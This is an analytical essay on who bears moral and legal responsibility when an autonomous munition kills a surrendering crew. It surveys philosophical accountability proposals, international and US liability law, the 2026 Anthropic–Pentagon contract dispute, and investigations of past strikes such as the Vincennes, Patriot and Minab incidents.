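Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because anyone who took it with a lethal one would be gambling with other people's lives. On this view, nobody could properly accept responsibility for the munition in advance, however willing they were. Everyone involved knows that armoured vehicles usually have crews, so it would be a poor excuse for the makers to say that the munition targets vehicles and that Taddeo and Blanchard count destroying equipment as a non-lethal purpose.

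Chomanski replies that the gambit could go wrong in two ways. One is that armies would not enforce it, and people who don't expect to be punished for losing the gambit will take it too easily. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's finding that American military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and that commanders, who have little reason to pursue an investigation, decide whether a case goes to trial.

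Armies might instead enforce it and make people too cautious. Chomanski compares these people to drug regulators, who get blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. The team's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer might likewise decide not to use an autonomous weapon that would have saved lives.

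The two problems are opposed, so an army is unlikely to suffer badly from both at once. They also apply to almost any scheme that threatens people with blame, and Chomanski does not conclude that we should abandon the gambit. The evidence for lax enforcement seems stronger, at least for the United States, because it comes from the same kind of institution that would run the scheme.

The gambit is meant for harm that nobody can predict, but the munition's attacks on surrendering crews are predictable because it lacks moral understanding. The commander can hope that no crew will surrender, but he knows that the munition would attack one that did. He would be accepting foreseeable harm, which needs a justification before the strike as well as someone to take responsibility after it.

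### Who takes the soldier's share?

When a soldier kills someone wrongly, the soldier takes part of the blame, and the commander may too. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, asks who takes the soldier's share of the blame when a machine does the killing. The machine cannot take it, because it is only a sophisticated tool. Schieman thinks the people who gave the machine its task are responsible, especially the commander.

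Schieman uses the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, to show how a commander can be to blame for killings committed by someone else. Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. Before this, he had said four times in a mental health screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he had told his battalion commander much the same, but his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman blames the superiors because they should have known that Green could not be trusted to tell civilians from fighters, but still holds Green fully to blame for the murders.

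Schieman sees a similarity between Green and a capable weapon that is blind to obvious moral facts, and so gives commanders three tasks:

- Find out what the weapon can recognise, and assume that its moral abilities are worse than they look.
- Restrict when, where and against what it operates, so that one can reasonably expect acceptable results.
- Add safeguards against the worst errors, such as fail-safes and limits on the munitions it carries.

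Navies have worked this way for decades. The US Navy's Captor, a mine that came into service in the late 1970s, launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It could not detect whether there was a war on, so commanders had to decide where and when to lay it. The Aegis system on American warships can defend a ship without human intervention, but policy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence at close range, where there is no time for a person to decide and a missile is easier to distinguish from a passing airliner.

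On this account, the commander has to think through in advance whatever the weapon does not understand. A platoon that loses radio contact can usually work out what its commander would want if the enemy surrenders. An autonomous munition cannot, so its commander has to consider the possibility of surrender before releasing it.

Sparrow would object that this is unfair to commanders. Schieman answers, "so much the worse for fairness", because only commanders can set the conditions in which others kill. That control is a good reason to give commanders demanding duties, but a weak reason to blame a commander who has fulfilled them. Green's superiors ignored repeated warnings, whereas the commander in the careful version of the example strike read the warning in the manual and acted on it.

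### Joint responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) spreads responsibility more widely. In one of Miller's examples, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies the video and confirms the report, their commander orders a strike, and an operator fires. They all have the same goal and rely on one another to achieve it. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

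Miller applies the idea to autonomous weapons. Leaders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, could cause unjust harm are responsible when it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Armies can also create responsibilities by writing them into people's jobs. For instance, an army could require an intelligence officer to report on the likelihood of surrenders before anyone releases the munition. If she never looked into it, she would be to blame, though she might not have been under her old job description.

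The weapon's lack of moral understanding matters more to Miller than to Schieman. Miller argues that AI systems cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence, and can only follow physical stand-ins for them, such as the colour of a uniform or the distance between a target and other people. Miller doubts that any stand-in will reliably match the moral property, and so calls for a ban on weapons that nobody can override after activation. Miller prefers weapons that need human approval for each attack but would, under certain strict conditions, allow weapons that a human can only override. On this view, the munition in the example should not have been in use if nobody could call it back.

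It is doubtful whether "joint" responsibility covers the makers. An analyst and an operator on the same drone crew clearly act together. An engineer who wrote the heat-matching software five years earlier did not act with this commander in the same way, and nobody involved had the goal of killing a crew that had surrendered. Miller could reply that people can be jointly responsible for an omission, such as never asking about surrender. This is plausible if they should have asked, but then we need to know whose job it was to ask. So the part of the proposal about designing jobs is probably more useful than the theory of joint action behind it.

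### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often say that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, that is, enough control that a weapon's effects reflect human decisions and can be attributed to people. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns this into two conditions that designers can work towards. The paper does not require anyone to approve each attack, but it denies that a human presence is enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

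Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To check this, one asks what the system would do if the facts were different. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use, software classified photographs of wolves and huskies well, but it was really looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. For the munition, one can ask about two situations:

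- If the crew were still fighting, would the munition attack?
- If the crew were surrendering, would it hold fire?

The munition nearly always does the right thing in the first situation and nearly always does the wrong thing in the second.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

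The same person has to understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Since neither group meets both requirements, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

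#### How the munition strains tracking

A weapon without moral understanding can still meet the tracking condition if people adapt its surroundings to its limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could have its own lane. Similarly, an army could use the munition only against uncrewed vehicles, so that its inability to recognise surrender would not matter. Using it only where surrender is unlikely also helps, but less reliably.

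Tracking has a consequence that sounds perverse. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that he meets both conditions, because the weapon does what he wants and he understands what he is doing. So a commander who wanted surrendering crews dead would have meaningful control over the munition, while one who wanted to spare them would not. This fits how we normally assign blame, since the murderous commander is fully culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that control is necessary for a system to be morally good but does not guarantee it.

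A more serious difficulty is deciding which reasons the weapon must track and how reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this depends on context and on moral judgements that people may dispute. A critic could object that the munition does not track surrender at all, while a supporter could argue that its low overall error rate shows it tracks the commander's reasons very well. The critic has the better argument if surrenders are at all likely where the munition operates.

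#### Why one informed person may not be enough

Tracing is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A test engineer might understand the munition thoroughly and feel responsible for its effects, yet have no say in where it is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly anticipate this problem, because they want people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. Anyone checking a weapon should therefore ask whether the person who understands it can also stop its release.

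In 2018 they doubted that commanders were ready for this. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would need to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the general's staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. A regulation that tells commanders to consider all this does not ensure that they can.

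### What makers owe to the people who use the weapon

Nobody can consent to a risk, restrict a weapon sensibly or meet the tracing condition without knowing what the weapon cannot do. The makers usually learn this first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the commander with an airline pilot, who has a duty to check the cockpit systems before relying on them. The pilot can check them only if the design allows it, so the designers have a duty not to make checking impossible or unduly difficult.

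The munition's makers must at least disclose the limit in words a commander will understand. Suppose the first page of the manual advertises 97% accuracy and page 212 says "not validated for *hors de combat* status". The makers have mentioned the problem, but many readers would never find the note or understand it. A better warning would say, "This weapon cannot tell when a crew has surrendered. It will usually attack them." The makers should also say what they tested and in what conditions, and send a correction if they later find another limit.

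Makers who warn users about a weapon's limits pass on some of the responsibility, as Sparrow accepts. Champagne and Tonkens write that American military practice goes further, because the armed forces certify equipment as fit for use and the operator then has sole responsibility. This practice helps in deciding whom to contact first, but it assigns makers too little blame. If makers warn an army that a munition may attack soldiers who are surrendering, and then learn that the army is using it beside a collapsing front line, they cannot reasonably say that their responsibility ended with the warning.

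Makers can also design around the limit. They could add a surrender detector, with the trade-offs that any detector brings, or a radio link that lets someone call off an attack. They could shorten the time the munition stays active, or restrict its target profile to uncrewed types of vehicle. How much they should do depends on cost and on what armies are likely to do with the weapon. If a cheap change would save many crews, leaving it out and printing a warning instead is hard to defend. If no redesign would help and the makers can foresee that armies will ignore the warning, they may have a duty not to sell the weapon.

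### When a maker restricts use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, and the US defence department disagreed over whether a maker may restrict how the military uses its AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the defence department, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department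 ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

*Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use* (Mills, 2026) reports the department's argument that the restrictions created unacceptable operational uncertainty. The concern is understandable, since an officer planning an operation does not want to wonder whether a supplier will decide that it is a prohibited use. The department's position also has a democratic justification, because voters can remove a government that uses force badly but cannot remove a company's managers. On this view, the law sets the limits, and commanders rather than suppliers should apply them.

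Open Magazine's *The Claude War* summarised Anthropic's position as being that Claude could help America fight its wars but could not kill without a human hand. The proposals above offer some support for such a limit. If designers who know of a danger share responsibility for the harm, as Miller holds, a company has a reason to refuse uses for which it thinks its product is unfit. "Any lawful use" also leaves much undecided, because releasing the munition might be lawful in one place and unlawful a few kilometres away, depending on whether crews there are likely to surrender. A commander cannot tell the difference without knowing the weapon's limits.

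A state may refuse to buy a product on terms it dislikes, and a company may refuse to sell one for a use it thinks is wrong. If they agree on a contract that allows every lawful use, the buyer takes on more of the duty to restrict the system, but the maker still has to explain what the system gets wrong. If the contract forbids use in autonomous weapons, the maker has set a clear limit, but a commander learns much less from a ban than from a description of how the system fails.

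The courts dealt with the narrower question of what a government may do to a supplier that refuses. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic, finding its designation as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic by telling military contractors to stop unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk.

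### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a nearby human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Suppose the army responds to the example strike by giving a sergeant a screen and a button that calls off attacks. She watches twelve munitions at once. When one of them picks a target, she sees a small infrared image for three seconds. One day a crew waves a white cloth, which hardly shows up in infrared, and she does not press the button. The army reports that a trained operator failed to intervene.

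The army added the operator to supply the understanding that the munition lacks, but gave her too little time and information to use it. That weakens the case for blaming her, even though pressing the button was her job and she did not do it. Miller describes a similar case, in which an operator can physically override a weapon but has no time to make a reliable judgement. Miller would let an army use such a weapon only if the stakes were very high, and would hold the commanders who decided to deploy it responsible for the results.

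A commander can end up in the same position as the sergeant. If the makers hid the problem with surrender and the army gave him no way to discover it, he could not have restricted the munition as Schieman requires. The "blank check" is in some ways a crumple zone that a person enters voluntarily. It has the advantage of putting a powerful person there instead of a junior one, but an inquiry could still focus on the commander's signature and overlook the engineers and officials who made the mistakes.

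To tell whether an operator is a scapegoat, an investigator can ask what the operator could see, how long she had to decide, whether she had the authority to stop the attack, and whether anybody had told her what to look for. If she had all she needed but was not paying attention, she is to blame. If she lacked something she needed, the investigator should look at whoever designed her job.

### Applying the proposals to the example strike

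The table applies each proposal to the example strike. Some entries are extrapolations, because none of the proposals was written for this munition.

| Proposal | Designer | Company | Commander | State | Whom it would blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance acceptance (Champagne and Tonkens) | Meet safety standards before deployment | Tell the signatory about surrender | Put any unwillingness to use the weapon on record | Find a senior person who freely accepts responsibility | The signatory, whether or not she was careless |
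| Moral gambit (Taddeo and Blanchard) | Make the system interpretable | Assess how predictable it is | Refuse, because the weapon is lethal | Forbid the gambit for lethal weapons | Those who went ahead anyway |
| Soldier's share (Schieman) | Build in fail-safes | Set and meet safety-testing standards | Learn the limits and restrict time, place and targets | Train commanders and set policy | Mainly the commander, if he knew or should have known |
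| Joint responsibility (Miller) | Let a human approve or at least override attacks | Share what it knows about the danger | Do not use a weapon that nobody can override | Prohibit such weapons and write duties into people's jobs | Everyone who knew or should have known, jointly |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Make the weapon respond to surrender, or make its limits easy to check | Ensure that users can understand it | Check that it suits the place, and accept responsibility for it | Provide training and clear roles | Whoever understood the limit and their own responsibility, and perhaps nobody if no one did |

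The proposals agree more than their theories suggest. None assigns blame to the munition, and all require that someone in authority know, before release, that it cannot recognise surrender. If the makers knew this and hid it, every proposal gives a reason to criticise them, because they prevented other people from consenting, restricting the weapon or understanding it. If the makers disclosed it clearly and the commander still released the munition where crews were likely to surrender, the commander is to blame on nearly any view, although Champagne and Tonkens would also hold the signatory responsible.

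The proposals disagree about the version of the strike in which everyone took proper care. Champagne and Tonkens would still blame the signatory. Taddeo and Blanchard, and probably Miller, would say that the mistake was using such a weapon at all, so the state that allowed it is more open to criticism than the commander. Schieman's account makes the commander responsible, but gives little reason to blame him if he met his duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that tracing succeeded, because someone understood the munition and accepted responsibility for it, but that tracking failed for this crew.

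The most defensible verdict on the careful version is that the commander, the makers and the state all owe the relatives an explanation, but none of them deserves blame unless a reasonable alternative would have spared the crew. The question of whether one existed applies to the makers and the state as much as to the commander, because he could choose only among the weapons they had given him.

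## Legal liability and the investigation of strikes

Legal liability need not match moral blame. After the example strike, a legal investigator would probably first examine the liability of the commander who released the munition, then that of his superiors and the weapon's makers, and finally what the state owes, each of which requires different proof.

### The commander's own crime

Killing a fighter who has surrendered is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The prosecutor has to prove that the accused killed the fighter, that the fighter was *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and that the accused knew the facts that gave the fighter this protection. A soldier who sees a white flag and fires anyway knows those facts. But if a commander releases an autonomous munition and the enemy crew surrenders afterwards, with no human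 watching, the commander does not know about the surrender. An autonomous weapon can therefore kill a fighter who has surrendered without anyone having the knowledge that the crime requires.

The prosecutor might argue instead that the commander knew in advance what the munition would do. Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule sets a different standard. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that this covers a result the accused means to cause or knows "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read these words as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who releases the munition over a column he knows to be surrendering meets that standard, but one who thinks there is a 2% chance of killing a crew that has surrendered does not.

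Suppose a general approves 200 releases of the munition in the earlier example, each ending in an attack with a 2% risk of killing a surrendering crew. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one attack kills such a crew is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The general could be almost certain that the campaign would kill a surrendering crew, although no commander could be certain about any one release. A court would probably not convict the general on this basis alone, since generals can be just as sure that some artillery shells will hit the wrong people.

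Some weapons leave less doubt about the result of an attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. Their maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The account does not suggest that anyone there had surrendered. But a commander who believed the maker's claim, and released the swarm over an area where he knew people were surrendering, would come close to having the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

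#### Is recklessness enough?

A negligent person, unlike a reckless one, may not have noticed a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen and guarded against. Crootof writes that the law of war crimes generally accepts recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The ICC reads Article 30 more narrowly, so a reckless commander might be convicted by another court but acquitted at the ICC.

Under Additional Protocol I, attacking someone who is *hors de combat*, such as a soldier who has surrendered, is a grave breach only if the attacker knows that they are. Proving recklessness therefore helps a prosecutor more when the victims are civilians than when they are soldiers who have surrendered.

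Even where recklessness is enough, lawyers disagree about what the accused must have recognised. Drawing on the work of the legal scholar Neha Jain, Danaher (2017) raises two questions in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. The first is whether the commander must have thought the risk was substantial, or only have seen a risk that the court considers substantial. The second is whether he must have foreseen the specific kind of harm, or only a general category that includes it. If foreseeing that the weapon may hit the wrong people is enough, almost anyone who releases an autonomous weapon has foreseen the harm. But if he must have foreseen attacks on surrendering crews, the case may depend on how clearly the manual described that danger.

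The commander in the careful version of the strike was probably not reckless, because he chose an area where no crew had surrendered for weeks. A commander who read the same warning but released the munition beside a collapsing front line was probably reckless. A commander who never opened the manual may only have been negligent.

### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for some crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. The main conditions are:

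- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime.
- The commander knew about it or should have known.
- The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime, or to have the culprits investigated and punished.

Crootof argues that the doctrine of command responsibility does not fit when an autonomous weapon takes the place of a human subordinate. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent a subordinate's crime only if there was a crime, and a machine that cannot act wilfully cannot commit one. A commander also cannot punish a machine and may not be able to stop it in time.

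Crootof also doubts that anyone could say when a commander has had enough warning. For example, it may be unclear whether one robot's unlawful act puts commanders on notice about that robot only or about every robot with the same software. For the munition, a report that one copy has attacked a surrendering crew is a warning about all of them, because every copy has the same flaw. A bigger obstacle to holding the commander liable is that the munition cannot commit a crime, however clear the warning.

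Sehrawat's *Autonomous Weapon System and Command Responsibility* nevertheless treats command responsibility as a theory that international criminal courts may apply to these weapons. They could certainly apply it when the subordinate is human. If a lieutenant deliberately released the munition over a surrendering column, and his colonel knew of the plan and did nothing, both could be guilty.

### Developers and the gap between design and attack

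An engineer may finish the munition's software years before anyone fires it, perhaps when her country is at peace. War crimes must have a connection to an armed conflict, so her lawyer could argue that she wrote the code before the conflict began. The prosecutor could reply that the crime was complete only when the munition killed someone in a war, and that her work was an early part of that crime. That reply is reasonable if she deliberately set the munition to hunt ambulances. It is much weaker if she only left out surrender detection, because she may not have known who would buy the munition or where they would use it.

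Suppliers can be guilty of war crimes. In 1946 a British military court convicted two executives of a German firm that had supplied poison gas to concentration camps during the war, because they knew what the camps used it for. The court acquitted one of the firm's technicians. But the executives knew about crimes their customer was already committing, while the munition's makers might know only that some future customer would probably kill a crew that had surrendered.

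The ICC can convict someone who merely assisted a crime only if they did so for the purpose of making it easier to commit. Makers who knew about the problem with surrender and shipped the munition anyway to meet a deadline behaved badly, but their purpose was to fulfil a contract. The ICC can try only people, so it could not try the company.

### State responsibility

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, even if nobody is guilty of a crime. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two central legal frameworks for violations involving autonomous weapons.

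Attributing a strike to a state is usually easy. Crootof argues that the munition's actions are attributable to the state that fields it, whether one compares the munition to a rifle or to a soldier. Proving a breach is harder, because under Additional Protocol I the crew's protection depends on whether the attacker recognised, or should have recognised, the surrender. The state could argue that nobody recognised the surrender, since the commander was not watching and the munition could not detect it.

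If a court accepted that argument, an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons with worse sensors. A more sensible test would be what an attacker taking every feasible precaution would have recognised. Under that test, the state probably broke the rule if it had an available piloted drone that would have shown the flag. If it had nothing else, the answer is less clear.

A state that has broken the rule owes reparation, which can include compensation, an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. Relatives may struggle to obtain any of these. They usually need their own government to take up the claim, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

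### Civil claims and the contractor defence

The relatives might also sue in a national court. American law lets people sue the federal government for some kinds of harm, but not for harm arising from combat in wartime. The relatives might sue the weapon's makers for negligence instead.

The makers could not defend themselves just by saying that the munition was unpredictable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, in negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. Attacks on surrendering crews were foreseeable in that sense.

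American makers have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned. His father blamed the design of the escape hatch, which opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
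2. The equipment met them.
3. The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

If the army approved a specification that left out surrender detection, and the makers stated the consequences plainly, the makers would have a good defence. If they knew that the munition would attack surrendering crews and hid this from an army that did not know, they would fail the third condition.

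In April 2026 the Court refused to extend the defence to contractors who depart from the government's instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) summarises the case, *Hencely v. Fluor*. Winston Hencely, a soldier, was injured in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. He sued Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber, for negligence, including poor supervision of the bomber. The Court held, by six votes to three, that federal law blocks such claims only when the contractor's conduct can count as the government's own. A manufacturer that promised the army a surrender detector and delivered one that did not work would therefore find it harder to use the defence.

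The dissenting judges worried that such lawsuits would expose sensitive documents and interfere with decisions in combat. That concern is serious, but the same documents may be the only evidence of whether the makers followed their instructions.

An enemy crew's relatives would probably still have a difficult case. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, some of the victims' families sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, partly because it thought forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack. *Hencely* concerned an American soldier and a contractor accused of disobeying instructions, so it may not help families like these.

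### Should the law change?

In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Jain (2016) proposes overlapping criminal and civil responsibility, so that a programmer, a seller and a commander could each be liable for their own part. Jain does not think one account of responsibility can cover everyone involved.

According to Danaher, the criminal part of the proposal depends on what kind of autonomy the weapon has. If it is what Jain calls strongly autonomous, meaning that it acts for reasons of its own, the law could borrow from the doctrine of innocent agency. Under this doctrine, if a woman gives her ten-year-old son poison mixed with sugar and asks him to put it in his father's tea, she is the murderer, although the son carried out the act. A commander who uses a machine to commit a crime could be guilty in the same way.

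The munition is at most "emergently" autonomous, meaning that its behaviour depends on unpredictable sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. The doctrine of innocent agency adds little here, because a commander who deliberately uses the munition to kill surrendering crews is already guilty, just as if he had used a rifle. The doctrine also requires intent or knowledge, so it does not cover a commander who never thought about surrender. Convicting him would require a law under which recklessness or negligence is enough. Danaher warns that making conviction too easy might discourage armies from developing and using potentially beneficial weapons.

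Crootof also discusses making negligence a war crime and notes precedents for this. In 1921, for example, a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded. But Crootof thinks criminal law should prohibit conduct that society wants to eliminate, whereas states will want to keep using autonomous weapons because they are useful.

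Crootof therefore proposes "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious violations of IHL by its autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which a victim can claim compensation.) This is strict liability, which domestic law often applies to lawful but risky activities such as keeping a dangerous animal. Victims would not have to trace a mistake through millions of lines of code. States would also have a reason to use such weapons less often. Under a negligence rule, a state that took proper care would pay nothing, however many it used.

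This proposal suits the example strike because the state can afford to pay and decided to use the munition. The relatives would not have to prove that the commander was reckless, but they would still have to prove a serious violation. In a later article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) addresses that limit by proposing a remedy for unintended and lawful harm. That article is about civilians, so the remedy might need to be extended to the crew. States would have to agree to either scheme, and a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war.

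Other writers doubt that existing law is enough. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate personal accountability for fully autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* notes that intent or negligence is hard to prove when the software is opaque. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that cover more than individual intent.

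Existing law covers a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous munition to kill people who have surrendered, and it makes states responsible for breaches by their forces. It deals poorly with carelessness, and victims have few ways to enforce it. A new crime of negligence would help address carelessness, but it would not help families who cannot bring a case to court.

### What investigators found in earlier cases

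#### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but the crew authorised the attack.

The US Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, although Crootof writes that Aegis itself mislabelled it. Aegis's data tapes showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military code. Investigators had to interview the crew to explain the difference, and they concluded that stress and expectation had probably distorted what crew members saw. Without the tapes, investigators might easily have believed that the airliner dived at the ship.

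Nobody on the ship or in the Navy was publicly punished. Iran brought a case at the ICJ, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault. Crootof takes this as a sign that states may be more willing to pay than to accept blame.

#### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot.

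A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path matched very broad criteria in the software. The system sent an identification query and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. In the Navy pilot's case, the system had misclassified his jet as a ballistic missile.

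There is no public record of a criminal trial in either case. The British findings help explain why, because they describe a combination of broad criteria, faulty equipment and incomplete training, and no single person who knowingly caused the deaths. Identifying a culprit was not much easier even though a human had approved the Tornado attack.

#### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones and autonomous weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Many news outlets ran headlines saying that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

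The panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed while operating autonomously, and it published no log of a particular attack. The manufacturer said that a human operator had to choose the target. The panel, which was monitoring an arms embargo, found that sending the weapon to Libya violated it. Nobody is publicly known to have faced charges over an attack. Even a proven autonomous attack need not have been unlawful, because retreating fighters are not necessarily *hors de combat*.

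Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that autonomous drones killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. There too, an investigator would need a record of what the drones detected and proof that they had chosen their own targets.

#### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2025 the US Navy published an investigation into another mistake on a ship with Aegis. A year earlier, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

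Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the investigators' reconstruction of the night. The data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had been unreliable for weeks, and people on the cruiser thought all the friendly jets had already landed. After the first report of an attack, almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave any order to stop.

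The Navy relieved the captain of his command in January 2025. It redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, including those about other steps to hold people accountable. The fleet commander wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk. Removing a captain requires much less proof than convicting one. Dickinson (2018) calls such administrative accountability overlooked in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

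U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's short public summary, attributes the incident to poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and a failure to challenge mistakes on the cruiser, and does not mention faulty equipment. Yet according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy spent $55 million after the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that human failings were the only cause.

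#### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Published accounts describe cruise missiles and targeting software, not an autonomous weapon.

A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions on the Minab strike in September. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission reported 157 deaths. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it rejected the idea that the missiles had missed a military site next door and concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the building. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires,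 and the finding that the United States intended to hit the building does not establish that it knew the building was a school.

AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school is still an allegation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, among other things. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

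The review could settle some of this, but it was still unpublished in late October. Members of Congress had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the review until after the November elections. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approved the strike knew about the school, should have known, or relied on software that nobody had checked.

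### Evidence for the example strike

Every route would first need proof that the crew had surrendered. The software's score for the vehicle would not help. If the munition sent back its last images before it exploded, they might show the flag. Otherwise the investigator would need witnesses, footage from another drone or the remains of the flag. It also matters when the flag went up, because no pilot or operator could have called off the attack if that happened one second before impact.

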